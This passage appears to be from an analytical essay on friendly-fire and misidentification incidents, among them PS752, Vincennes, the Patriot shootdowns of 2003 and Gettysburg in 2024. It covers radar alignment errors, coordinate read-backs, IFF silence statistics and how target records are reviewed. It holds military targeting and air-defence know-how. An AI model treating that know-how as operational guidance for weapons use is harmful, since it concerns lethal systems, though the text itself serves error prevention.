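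For a fixed ground target and a bomb that can kill at 100 metres, the errors in the table and a reliable heading give a minimum distance of 232 + 100, or about 330 metres. If the heading may be off by one degree, the minimum rises to about 680 metres. A commander who finds a 3 percent risk too high can use a factor of three instead of two. The formula also assumes that someone knows the nearest friendly unit's position, which has its own error and age.

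These measures work for errors of a few degrees or a few hundred metres. The errors in the worst recorded cases were too large for any reasonable margin to cover.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American and allied troops were using. Expecting retaliation, it placed mobile air-defence launchers around Tehran but left the airspace open. At 06:12 Flight PS752, a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737, took off from Tehran's Imam Khomeini airport for Kyiv. By 06:15 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had fired two missiles at it from one of the launchers. All 176 people on board died. Iran admitted responsibility after three days of denials.

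The launcher was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's July 2020 factual report, *PS752 Accident Investigation*, the crew moved it and then did not follow the procedure for aligning its system with north. The mistake added 107 degrees to the direction of everything its radar detected.

When it was detected, the airliner was south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees. The operator's screen showed it at 143 + 107 = 250 degrees, which is west-south-west, flying north-east towards Tehran. An airliner leaving the capital therefore looked like an intruder arriving from the direction of Iraq. The investigators' report put the false course at 52 degrees, but it should be 309 + 107 − 360 = 56, a small error that doesn't affect the explanation. Binnie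 noticed in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that the investigators' map has 56.

An error of this size displaces an object by 1.6 times its range. An aircraft 12 kilometres away appears about 19 kilometres from its true position. But a rotation does not change the aircraft's distance, speed or height. The airliner was flying within 14 degrees of a straight line to the launcher, and it appeared to be doing so on the rotated screen too. The operator could not tell from the track alone that the picture was wrong, and needed outside information, such as the known direction of the airport.

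The operator could still have seen from the aircraft's height and speed that it was climbing like an airliner that had just taken off. Missile experts whom the Canadian government consulted said the misalignment should not have affected either reading, but they did not know how precisely this model displays height.

According to Iran's final report of March 2021, the operator detected the target at 06:13:56 and reported it to his coordination centre at 06:14:19. The message never reached the centre and is not in its recordings. Having heard nothing, he fired 20 seconds after his call. Iran's procedures forbade operators to fire when they could not reach the centre. The first missile exploded near the aircraft about 17 seconds after launch, and the aircraft's radio signals stopped. The radar was still tracking a target, so he fired again at 06:15:09.

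The Iranian investigators describe a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They conclude that nobody would have targeted the aircraft if any one of these had not happened.

In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of officials and military specialists reviewed this account using classified intelligence and public material. The team accepted much of it and thought that the launcher was probably misaligned and that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target. It found no sign of a planned attack and nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval. It used the 105 degrees given in Iran's final report rather than the 107 reported a year earlier, which changes the false bearing by only two degrees.

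Iran and the Canadian team disagree about how the misalignment arose. Iran's final report dates it to 04:54, when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres. The Canadian team doubted this because a launcher that drives such a short distance under its own power does not normally need realignment. Crews do normally switch the system off when they carry it by trailer, and it can then lose its north reference. The team considered it possible that this caused the misalignment but could not confirm it. If so, the launcher may have been misaligned since it arrived, around midnight.

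Iran and the Canadian team also disagree about whether anyone could have noticed the error in time. According to Iran, the launcher was on standby from the move until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest level of alert would have been on standby, and judged that the launcher had probably been operating the whole time. Nine flights had left the airport that morning before PS752, four of them after 04:54, and each would have appeared to come from the wrong direction. If the operator reported them as he was supposed to, his superiors had several chances to see that his directions did not match theirs.

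The rest of the dispute depends largely on the standby claim. If the radar was off, the earlier departures could not have exposed the error, and the fault was switching on a weapon without checking its heading. If it was on, the Government of Canada team has the stronger case that the command failed as well as the operator. Iran published no launcher recordings that would settle the matter, and its accident investigators considered the military's conduct outside their remit. Canada was seeking reparations, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence, but its objection to the standby claim is still persuasive because it rests mostly on Iran's own statements about the alert.

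The lack of contact with command is also unresolved. The head of the Guards' aerospace force suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, if there was an outage at all. It noted that a general failure should have cut off other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that this happened.

The aircraft's correct position was available the whole time. Its transponder was working, civil radar was following it, and the military had cleared the flight to start its engines at 05:55. Iran has not shown whether any of this information reached the launcher. With a list of expected departures, the crew would have known that an airliner was about to appear in the south-east. Its absence there, together with an unknown aircraft at the same range in the south-west, would have been a strong hint that the sensor was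 showing the airliner in the wrong place.

### Good weapons with the wrong coordinates

In Iran the radar's heading was wrong. In two other cases, the equipment measured correctly and the wrong numbers entered the system afterwards.

On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on or near a command post that American troops shared with Afghan allies. Hamid Karzai, who soon became the country's interim leader, was there. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and injured 20, according to a press report in Backspace's *friendly fire deaths traced to dead battery* (2002). Pentagon officials announced five Afghan deaths that day, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reported six.

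An Air Force controller on the ground used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that he first calculated them in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, then a few minutes later in decimal degrees, the format the Air Force wanted. He then replaced the receiver's low battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, as programmed, and he passed those coordinates to a bomber as the target.

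Most of this explanation comes from a defence official who spoke to the press in March 2002, when US Central Command had still not publicly explained the accident. Time's *the curse of friendly fire* repeated it years later, except that in its version the receiver itself sent the new aim point to the bomber. The difference matters to a designer because a person reading out numbers can be asked to confirm them, while an automatic transmission needs a check inside the device.

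The bomb seems to have worked. According to the Monitor, this type should land within 13 metres of its coordinates. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a summary of that day's Pentagon briefing, puts the explosion about 100 metres from the American and Afghan troops, while the press report in Backspace puts it on the command post. On either account, a more accurate bomb would not have saved anyone, because the aim point was at or close to the troops' position.

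StrategyPage reports that the Pentagon concluded troops needed more training with their equipment. Training may help, but it relies on a person under fire remembering a device's quirk. A receiver that started up with an empty target field, or that clearly labelled the displayed coordinates as its own position, would have made the mistake much harder to make.

On 6 March 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters on a live-fire exercise dropped eight bombs on an inhabited area outside the training range near Pocheon, close to the border with North Korea, injuring dozens of people, both civilians and soldiers. Four days later, the air force reported in interim findings that the lead pilot had flown with the wrong target coordinates and missed three opportunities to check them. The second pilot had the right coordinates, but he was concentrating on keeping formation and dropped his bombs when the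 leader did.

The correct position was therefore available in one of the two cockpits when the bombs fell. If the aircraft had compared their target coordinates automatically, or if each pilot had read his to the other, the mismatch would have been obvious. Instead, the second aircraft copied the first one's error, much as fifteen bombers copied their leader's near Saint-Lô in 1944.

### Choosing checks that catch the error

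The three cases need different checks, since a crew can align a radar perfectly and still enter the wrong target. The table lists the errors each main safeguard catches and how a satellite navigation failure affects it.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Without satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realignment after a move or power loss | Wrong heading | Wrong target coordinates | Works if a gyroscope finds north, but not if the heading comes from satellite receivers |
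| Check against a known landmark | Wrong heading or own position | Errors in the landmark's recorded position | Works if surveyors fixed the landmark beforehand |
| Check against a known aircraft | Wrong heading, own position or clock | Errors that the aircraft's reported position shares | Positions that aircraft broadcast may be missing or wrong, but civil radar still works |
| Read-back of coordinates | Mishearing and mistyping | Coordinates that were wrong at the start | Works, but more coordinates come from reading maps by hand |
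| Second source | Faults in one source | Faults common to both | Two satellite receivers may fail together |
| Refusal near one's own position | Own position entered as the target | Any other wrong target | Fails if the stored own position is out of date |

**Realignment.** The safest rule is that after the vehicle moves or the system loses power, the launcher cannot fire until the crew has reset the heading and checked it against an outside reference. The rule has to cover power loss because, if the Canadian doubts are right, the 100-metre move in Tehran was harmless and a shutdown during transport caused the misalignment. Neighbouring launchers should take turns realigning, as with restarting the Patriots.

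The crew can quickly check the direction the radar reports for an object against its known direction, using a surveyed mast or hill, or an airliner tracked by civil radar. An error of 107 degrees would be obvious without calculation.

Detecting small errors requires averaging many readings, which works here because the crew averages the difference between the radar and the reference. A heading error of 0.1 degrees displaces an object 20 kilometres away by 35 metres, which is too little to notice in a single reading with a random error of 100 metres. After 33 readings, the random error of the average falls to about 17 metres, and the 35-metre offset starts to stand out.

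An operator can identify which setting is wrong by checking two references in opposite directions from the radar, but not by checking only one. If the heading is one degree too far clockwise, an object 20 kilometres north of the radar appears 350 metres too far east, and one 20 kilometres south appears 350 metres too far west. If the radar's own position is wrong, both objects appear shifted in the same direction. If the clock is wrong, stationary landmarks appear in the right place, but aircraft appear ahead of or behind their true positions along their paths.

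**Read-back.** In a read-back, the person who receives the coordinates repeats them to the sender, who checks them. The sender has to check them against the original document or measurement, because if he has typed a wrong digit into his screen, the read-back will match the screen. A read-back would also have failed in Afghanistan, where the bomber's crew could have repeated every digit correctly and the controller would have agreed.

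The crew would have done better to convert the coordinates and read back the target's direction and distance from the controller. The distance would have been about zero. People do not easily notice that a long string of digits describes their own position, but they know roughly how far away the enemy is. This kind of read-back requires the crew to know where the controller is.

A position check needs a second source that is independent of the first. Two launchers that take their heading from the same faulty reference will agree and both be wrong, as will two displays fed by the same faulty radar. At Pocheon the second pilot's coordinates were an independent source, but nobody used them before the release. The system should compare the two sources itself and stop if they differ by more than the error budget allows, because crews who are busy flying or fighting may skip the check.

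**Refusing one's own position.** In the last check, the device calculates the distance between the target and itself, and refuses the target if that distance is below a set minimum. In Afghanistan the distance was reportedly zero, so any minimum would have caught the error. A check inside the bomber could also cover other friendly units, but only those whose positions the bomber receives over a data link.

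Refusing outright can endanger troops who are about to be overrun, because they sometimes call for fire very close to themselves. The system can allow such fire after a separate, deliberate confirmation that states the distance. The confirmation should not be a button that people press routinely, or they will also press it when the warning is real.

### When satellite navigation fails

Jamming or ordinary faults can remove satellite positions over a wide area. A parked launcher is affected fairly little because its last good position is still correct, and it only needs a way to confirm that it has not moved. The loss matters mainly for its clock, if it takes the time from satellites, and for any aircraft whose broadcast positions it was using as references.

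When they lose satellite navigation, moving vehicles and aircraft fall back on inertial navigation, which works out position from measured accelerations and turns. In a typical aircraft system, the position error grows by around one nautical mile per hour, or about 31 metres a minute. This drift uses up the budget's 30-metre allowance for own position after one minute. After ten minutes, the own-position error is about 310 metres, which raises the combined error for a single reading from 116 metres to about 330. The minimum distance to friendly forces has to grow with the error, so a system that keeps a fixed safety distance becomes less safe every minute.

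A plausible but false satellite position is worse than no position, because the receiver raises no alarm to prompt the crew to switch to other methods. Every check that uses the position becomes unreliable, and the refusal rule protects the wrong place. Comparing the satellite position with the inertial one can reveal a sudden jump, because a truck cannot move two kilometres in a second, but a slow divergence is harder to tell from normal drift.

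At least one reference should work without satellites, such as a surveyed landmark or a civil radar that measures an aircraft's position from the radar's own echoes. After the first missile exploded near Flight PS752 and the aircraft's signals stopped, only this kind of radar still recorded its position.

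## Keeping the right identity on each track

A track can have a current, accurate position and still have the wrong identity. The software stores labels such as "friendly" and "hostile" with each track and must assign each new reading to a track. If it assigns a friendly fighter's reading to a hostile drone's track, the screen shows the fighter as hostile even though every measurement was correct.

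### Matching readings to tracks

Suppose a ship and a radar aircraft each report an object at about the same place. Software usually treats the two reports as one object if measurement error alone could explain the distance between them. If the ship's radar is typically off by 100 metres along each axis of the map and the aircraft's radar by 50 metres, the difference between their reports of one object is typically

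√(100² + 50²) ≈ 112 m

along each axis. With bell-curve errors, 99 percent of such pairs lie within about 340 metres of each other, so a designer might use that distance as the limit. Engineers call the area inside the limit a gate, like the range gate of the Patriot at Dhahran.

Two fighters flying 200 metres apart fit inside one gate, so the software can merge them into a single track with a single identity. It can also split one fighter into two tracks. A 1-degree heading error displaces a radar's reports by 350 metres at 20 kilometres, which puts them outside the gate more often than not. Any gate size allows both errors, but a wider gate causes more mergers and a narrower one causes more splits.

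Identities can also move to the wrong track when two objects come close together. In the example below, a friendly fighter and a hostile drone fly along the same line, and both are further along than the software predicted. The fighter is at 200 metres and the drone at 450. The table gives the distance from each predicted position to each new reading.

| Track | Reading at 200 m (really the fighter) | Reading at 450 m (really the drone) |
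|---|---|---|
| Friendly fighter, predicted at 0 m | 200 m | 450 m |
| Hostile drone, predicted at 300 m | 100 m | 150 m |

A simple tracker accepts the closest pair first. That pair is the drone's track and the fighter's reading, 100 metres apart, so the software labels the fighter hostile. The drone's reading is 450 metres from the fighter's track and outside its gate, so the software starts a new, unidentified track for the drone. The fighter's old track coasts, still labelled "friendly", but no longer corresponds to any aircraft.

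A better tracker compares complete assignments, for example by choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared distances. The correct assignment scores 200² + 150² = 62,500 and the wrong one 100² + 450² = 212,500. This method fails when two aircraft fly closer together than the radar's error, because both assignments then fit almost equally well. Some trackers keep both possibilities open until later readings separate the aircraft. These readings show that two aircraft left the crossing, but not always which is which. When the identities remain unclear, the safe response is to remove both labels until somebody identifies the aircraft again.

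### How a label outlives its evidence

A track can get its identity from an IFF reply, a position report over the data link, a flight plan, the type of radar the aircraft is using, or the way it flies. An operator can also enter the identity by hand. If a fighter answered IFF correctly four minutes ago, its track can still be labeled friendly, provided the track has followed the same fighter since.

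The condition fails whenever the track breaks. If a radar loses a fighter flying at 250 metres per second for 20 seconds, the fighter can be anywhere within about 5 kilometres of its last position. If two objects then appear in that area, neither should inherit the old label automatically. The system therefore needs to record when each track was last identified and whether anything has interrupted the track since then. A ten-second-old reply is less reliable than a four-minute-old one if the first track has crossed another since its reply and the second has been uninterrupted.

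Sharing tracks adds another way to lose an identity. On a data link, each track has a number so operators on different ships can talk about the same object. When two ships have numbered the same aircraft separately, the system keeps one number and frees the other. An operator who later enters the discarded number may get no answer, or information about a different aircraft that now has that number.

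### What an IFF reply shows

When a transponder replies to an IFF interrogation, the antenna's direction and the delay before the reply show roughly where the reply came from. The software attaches the reply to a track at that position. Civil aircraft also reply to some interrogations, giving a four-digit code and their altitude. Military modes add encryption, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

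Mode 5, the newest military mode, replaces Mode 4. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, an assessment in the fiscal year 2014 report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes how it works. Transponders wait a random time before replying so that replies from aircraft close together don't overlap. Mode 5 also has a lethal interrogation, a query that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon as a last attempt to get a friendly reply. Mode 5 transponders answer this query even when the crew has left them on standby.

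The last query helps when a pilot has forgotten to switch the transponder on, but not when the transponder has failed completely or a fault keeps the reply from reaching the right track on the ship. DOT&E also found weaknesses on the shooter's side in a 2013 joint test off the American east coast, in which aircraft flew 272 sorties against several air-defence systems. Both Patriot and Aegis, the combat system that connects radars, computers and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, needed to improve their use of the last query. The Aegis ship could not join at the start because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 equipment were wrong. Some units identified aircraft by Mode 5 but could not pass the result to others over Link 16 because they had different versions of the message standard.

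Link 16 provides a second form of identification. Each connected aircraft broadcasts its own position and identity in a message called PPLI (precise participant location and identification), which the ship matches to its radar tracks. The aircraft sends this message without a request from the ship, and the message identifies the individual aircraft as well as its side. But this identification depends on the link and on the same matching process as every other report. If a report is 12 seconds old and the software does not extrapolate it, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second is 3 kilometres from the reported position, far outside a 340-metre gate.

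### What silence shows

Neither method has a reply that means "hostile", and a fault on the aircraft or the ship can silence a friend. How much a missing reply shows depends on how many friendly and hostile tracks there are:

friendly share of silent tracks = (friends × failure rate) ÷ (friends × failure rate + hostiles)

Suppose a ship has 95 friendly and 5 hostile tracks on its screen, and 5 percent of friends fail to answer. On average 4.75 friends are silent, along with all 5 hostiles. Friends make up 4.75 ÷ 9.75, or 49 percent, of the silent tracks, so a crew that shot at every silent track would be firing at its own side nearly half the time.

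| Friendly tracks | Hostile tracks | Friends that fail to answer | Friendly share of silent tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 1% | 16% |
| 95 | 5 | 5% | 49% |
| 95 | 5 | 20% | 79% |
| 95 | 5 | 100% (the ship's own IFF is down) | 95% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

During a heavy attack, with as many hostile tracks as friendly ones, a track's failure to answer IFF is good evidence that it is a threat. Once the attack is over and the ship's own aircraft are returning, the same silence is weak evidence, even with the same equipment. If the ship's IFF is down, silence is not evidence of a threat, because every friendly track is silent too.

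Repeating an IFF query helps less than it seems to, because a broken transponder will still be broken a second later. If failures were independent, a second query would cut the share of friends that stay silent from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the friendly share of silent tracks from 49 percent to under 5 percent. But if lasting faults cause four of those five percentage points, the friendly share falls only to 43 percent. A different kind of evidence helps more. If the data link misses one friend in ten, and its faults are independent of the IFF's, only 0.5 percent of friends are missing from both, and friends make up about 9 percent of the tracks missing from both.

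The hard part of that calculation is whether the two kinds of message fail independently, because one faulty computer can lose both. Missing messages also don't show where the fault lies. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises this question about the F-15Es that Kuwait shot down in 2026.

### Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. Although the Americans did not harm their own side, the case is an unusually well documented example of a wrong identity on a correctly measured track. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which had the recordings of the ship's Aegis system.

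*Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a military and civil airport where the Americans knew Iran had F-14 fighters. The airliner gave a civil IFF reply, but one operator also saw a military reply, which he associated with an F-14. The operator had to set the distance from which his equipment would accept replies. The investigators thought he had set it while the airliner was near the airport and had not changed it as the airliner flew on, so the military reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

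The airliner's track number also changed. *Vincennes* first tracked it as 4474, while the frigate *Sides* tracked it as 4131. The system matched the two tracks and kept 4131. According to later accounts, it then reused 4474 for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone on *Vincennes* who looked up 4474 would have seen a descending aircraft.

Several crew members reported that the approaching aircraft was descending and speeding up, as it might in an attack. The recordings show that it climbed the whole time and was at about 12,000 feet when the captain fired. The investigators mostly blamed stress and expectation, saying that the crew believed they faced an F-14 and fitted the data to that belief. The reused track number is a more ordinary explanation for at least some of the reports. Both explanations can be true, since an operator who expected an attack had little reason to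 check the number.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and its measurements of the airliner were correct. But the design made mistakes easy. The IFF distance setting did not follow the track, the track number could change while people were using it, and the large screens did not display altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive values on a small display.

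The crew could have known that the aircraft was climbing, that it was sending a civil code and that it had taken off from an airport with scheduled flights. Someone looked for it in the timetable, but it had left almost half an hour late and the crew did not match it to a flight. An officer warned that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the commander of the nearby *Sides* judged that it was not a threat. But the whole flight lasted about seven minutes, and the captain was directing a gun battle for most of that time. The ship had the information that would have corrected him, but nobody read the altitude again and told him clearly that the aircraft was climbing.

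### Patriot, 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns of the 2003 Iraq war were friendly fire, and the computer played a larger part in them. On the night of 22 to 23 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery guarding the base shot down the trailing aircraft, killing both crew members. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), American investigators found that the battery had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. They thought the aircraft's IFF was probably not working.

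The UK board of inquiry accepted that an IFF failure was likely, probably caused by a power fault that gave the Tornado's crew no warning. It put as much weight on the Patriot's rules for classifying tracks. These rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path as it descended to land happened to fit them. The software labelled the aircraft a missile based on its movement, not on direct observation of what it was, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the label.

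The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training taught them to react fast and trust the system. They had no way to know that the Tornado's transponder had failed, but they could have known that Iraq was not expected to use such missiles, as Shukla points out, and that Allied aircraft were flying home to the base they were guarding. The British board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew also lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace, so they couldn't easily ask someone with a better view.

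Two days later an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting him. No one was hurt. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that Mode 4 had performed poorly and that nobody had fixed the weakness, although training exercises had already revealed it. It also found that batteries received too little information from other sensors, and that the system ran largely automatically, which encourages automation bias. The board wanted operators to have more control.

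The board's explanation of the losses is similar to the silent-track calculation, but on a larger scale. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties within range of about 60 Patriot units, which gave the systems millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. Mislabeling one observation in a million would produce several false threats, while Iraq fired few ballistic missiles. A designer who tests mainly against incoming missiles learns how often the system misses a threat, but very little about how often it reports a false one.

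The equipment and the people who set its rules deserve more of the blame here than in the *Vincennes* case, because the batteries did what their software and training prepared them to do. The surrounding traffic still gave the crews reason for doubt, but they had little time and almost no outside information to check it.

### Gettysburg, 2024

*Gettysburg* had far better equipment. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was the first cruiser of its class to receive a deep modernisation that improved its air defences. All the aircraft involved had Mode 5 and Link 16. In the early hours of 22 December 2024 (late on 21 December GMT), the cruiser still shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The US Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with names and punishments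 blacked out.

*Gettysburg* directed air defence for the carrier's whole group. Shukla, drawing on the investigation, reports that the ship had deployed with known problems in its IFF, its Link 16 and its Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from ships and radar aircraft into shared tracks. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer logged an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day, when there should have been none. Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening.

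In the last five hours, the IFF failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody reported the failures to the group's commanders. If the log counted the same kind of event, the failure rate had roughly doubled, from about one every two hours to one an hour. The crew could have noticed this from their own log.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators, to whom crew members described several intermittent IFF faults. The table adds the effect each fault would probably have had on an operator's screen.

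| Fault | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Stale IFF displays | Old replies stay on the screen, away from the aircraft that sent them |
| Mode 5 replies not displayed | A friendly aircraft that answers looks silent |
| IFF not matching CEC tracks | A reply arrives but does not label the shared track |
| Spiral IFF tracks | The reply's track no longer follows the aircraft |

In each case the aircraft's transponder can be working perfectly. All four faults are intermittent, which makes them more dangerous than a complete failure. The crew will soon suspect the equipment if no aircraft appears as friendly, but if most do, a missing label seems to reflect something about the aircraft rather than a fault in the equipment.

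The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen earlier that evening. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and the carrier kept some of its returning jets in the air to help with the defence. This surprised the captain of *Gettysburg*, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors about it, Air Force Times reports. His crew had not helped plan the strike. According to Shukla, they had only a couple of printed briefing slides, which did not include the plan for the defending fighters.

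As the last jets headed back, the watch in the ship's combat information centre changed. The new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had to reduce the coverage of its main radar because a helicopter was landing, and that the radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The investigators found that people on *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and Link 16 were working.

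Both beliefs affect the calculation about silent tracks. If no friends are in the air, every silent track is hostile, and if the IFF works, silence is at least some evidence that a track is hostile. But several friends were in the air and the ship could not rely on receiving their IFF replies, so the crew could infer almost nothing from a track's silence. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

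The lead jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. An aircraft on approach flies low and towards the carrier, as an attacking missile would. By Shukla's timeline, *Gettysburg* detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and fired at the lead jet in self-defence about a minute later. About 40 seconds after that, it fired a second missile at the other jet, five nautical miles behind.

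The crew of the lead jet thought the missile was meant for a drone, and ejected when it turned towards them. The pilot of the trailing jet lit his afterburners, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him after its motor had burned out. The cruiser was also tracking a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. The cruiser's own helicopter was approaching the deck during the first launch and was still close by during the second. Nobody had warned its pilots, who were wearing night-vision goggles, before the first launch.

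Others noticed the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the carrier group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols on a track that the screens had been showing as an enemy missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times, citing the investigation, reports that the group's battle watch captain, the officer on the carrier who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

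The delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, because nobody had raised the alarm before that missile launched. Only a very quick order could have prevented the second shot, which came 40 seconds later. But for the rest of those five minutes, only the restraint of the cruiser's crew protected the third jet. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it. Shukla argues that this suits a group whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control. That seems right, but the carrier's staff did not know how bad the faults were, so nothing prompted them to tighten control.

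The investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they also found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack. The cruiser's log recorded the IFF faults, and the approach controllers knew the lead jet was there because it had checked in with them. Either fact should have been enough to make someone hold fire, but the new watch had not taken in the log, and the controllers were on a different ship.

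The equipment's role is harder to establish. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but also listed the IFF malfunction among the causes. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's press summary, mentions only training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people speaking up to stop a mistake. In the passage that The War Zone quotes, the investigation itself lists the deficient IFF and the Link 16 position reports among the circumstances behind the captain's error, but blames him because he could have understood the faults and allowed for them.

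Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a different account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the report came out. He wrote that the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and will not fire at a track that has replied. By his account, an operator did get a valid reply from the jet earlier, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, lost the jet, and labelled it a hostile missile when it reappeared. If so, the correct identification was lost with the old track, and the new track started with no history.

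Eyer also alleged that software faults had delayed three kinds of message inside the ship's computers: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports from electronic-warfare operators, who recognise aircraft by their radar signals. One of those operators had identified the jet and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck. If one computer delayed all three, the ship did not have three independent checks. Eyer said the Navy knew of software faults when it delivered the program and did not tell the crew.

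Eyer's sources are anonymous, and the public parts of the investigation do not confirm most of these details. They do support the general claim about software. A Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. But Eyer's conclusion that the shootdown was inevitable goes too far, because he also thought a spoken warning from the operators might have stopped it. He says someone on the carrier did identify the jet as friendly over the air-defence radio, but not forcefully enough.

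The link to the 2013 test is only suggestive. DOT&E had asked for another joint test of Aegis to show that the Navy had corrected its handling of the last query. *Gettysburg* ran much newer software eleven years later, and the public accounts do not establish whether any of the old faults remained. They do show that a ship can have a last query that does not work when it is needed.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown, and its surface-warfare training organisation had started 15 initiatives, according to The War Zone. In 2026 the admiral responsible for the Navy's combat systems said that software updates reach ships at sea faster than they used to, Military Embedded Systems reported. He was speaking about combat systems generally, not about IFF.

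*Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the 45 days before the shootdown, and a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. More joint practice should help crews understand each other's return plans, but it will not ensure that the next watch knows the IFF failed an hour ago. That requires either a handover in which outgoing operators must state the condition of every identification system, or a display that marks the IFF as unreliable after repeated resets, so that operators no longer treat a missing reply as evidence about an aircraft's identity.

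The money and the number of courses show effort, but a better measure of the repair would be how often valid Mode 5 replies now reach the right track on the ship, and how often the software drops or misplaces them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the investigation, accepted part of the blame for not weighing the ship's faults together with the group's lack of practice. According to Air Force Times, he wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question what they were told.

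## Re-checking stored target records before a strike

Planners who want to strike a building may have years to study it, because it stays in one place, whereas the crew of *Gettysburg* had about a minute to identify what they were looking at. Intelligence agencies therefore keep databases of fixed targets in peacetime, and planners draw on them when a war starts. Each record holds at least the site's coordinates, its function (a naval headquarters, for instance) and the date of its last review.

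For a building, speed multiplied by age is zero, so the coordinates stay correct however old they get. The function may not. An army can wall off part of a base and let a clinic move in, while the record keeps the old label until somebody edits it. The share of sites whose use has changed grows with age:

share changed = 1 − (1 − yearly rate of change)^years

If one site in a thousand changes its use each year, a list of 1,000 ten-year-old records contains about 10 sites that have changed. At one in a hundred, it contains about 96. Both rates are assumptions, and some of the changed sites would still be military. Still, a long list of old records almost certainly contains some wrong labels, and nobody knows which ones. A wrong label can also endanger the side using the list, for instance if its own troops now occupy a barracks listed as the enemy's.

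The review date can mislead in the same way as a time stamp that software adds when data arrives. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in 2025, the record may look recent although the satellite image behind it dates from 2013. A record therefore needs to show the date of the newest evidence for the site's function separately from the date of the last edit.

### What a review involves

A review starts with a new satellite image, which an analyst compares with the image used for the record. New walls, entrances or roads show that the old evidence no longer supports the site's label, though they do not prove that its function has changed.

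Images rarely show what happens inside a building, so the analyst also has to establish its current use from other sources, such as local maps, telephone directories, websites and people who have been there. These sources have to be independent of the target database, because a map with a label copied from the database will match it even if the label is wrong.

The planner then marks every school, hospital and home that the weapon could damage, allowing for location error, and checks the target against the no-strike list. This database of places that forces must not attack also goes out of date.

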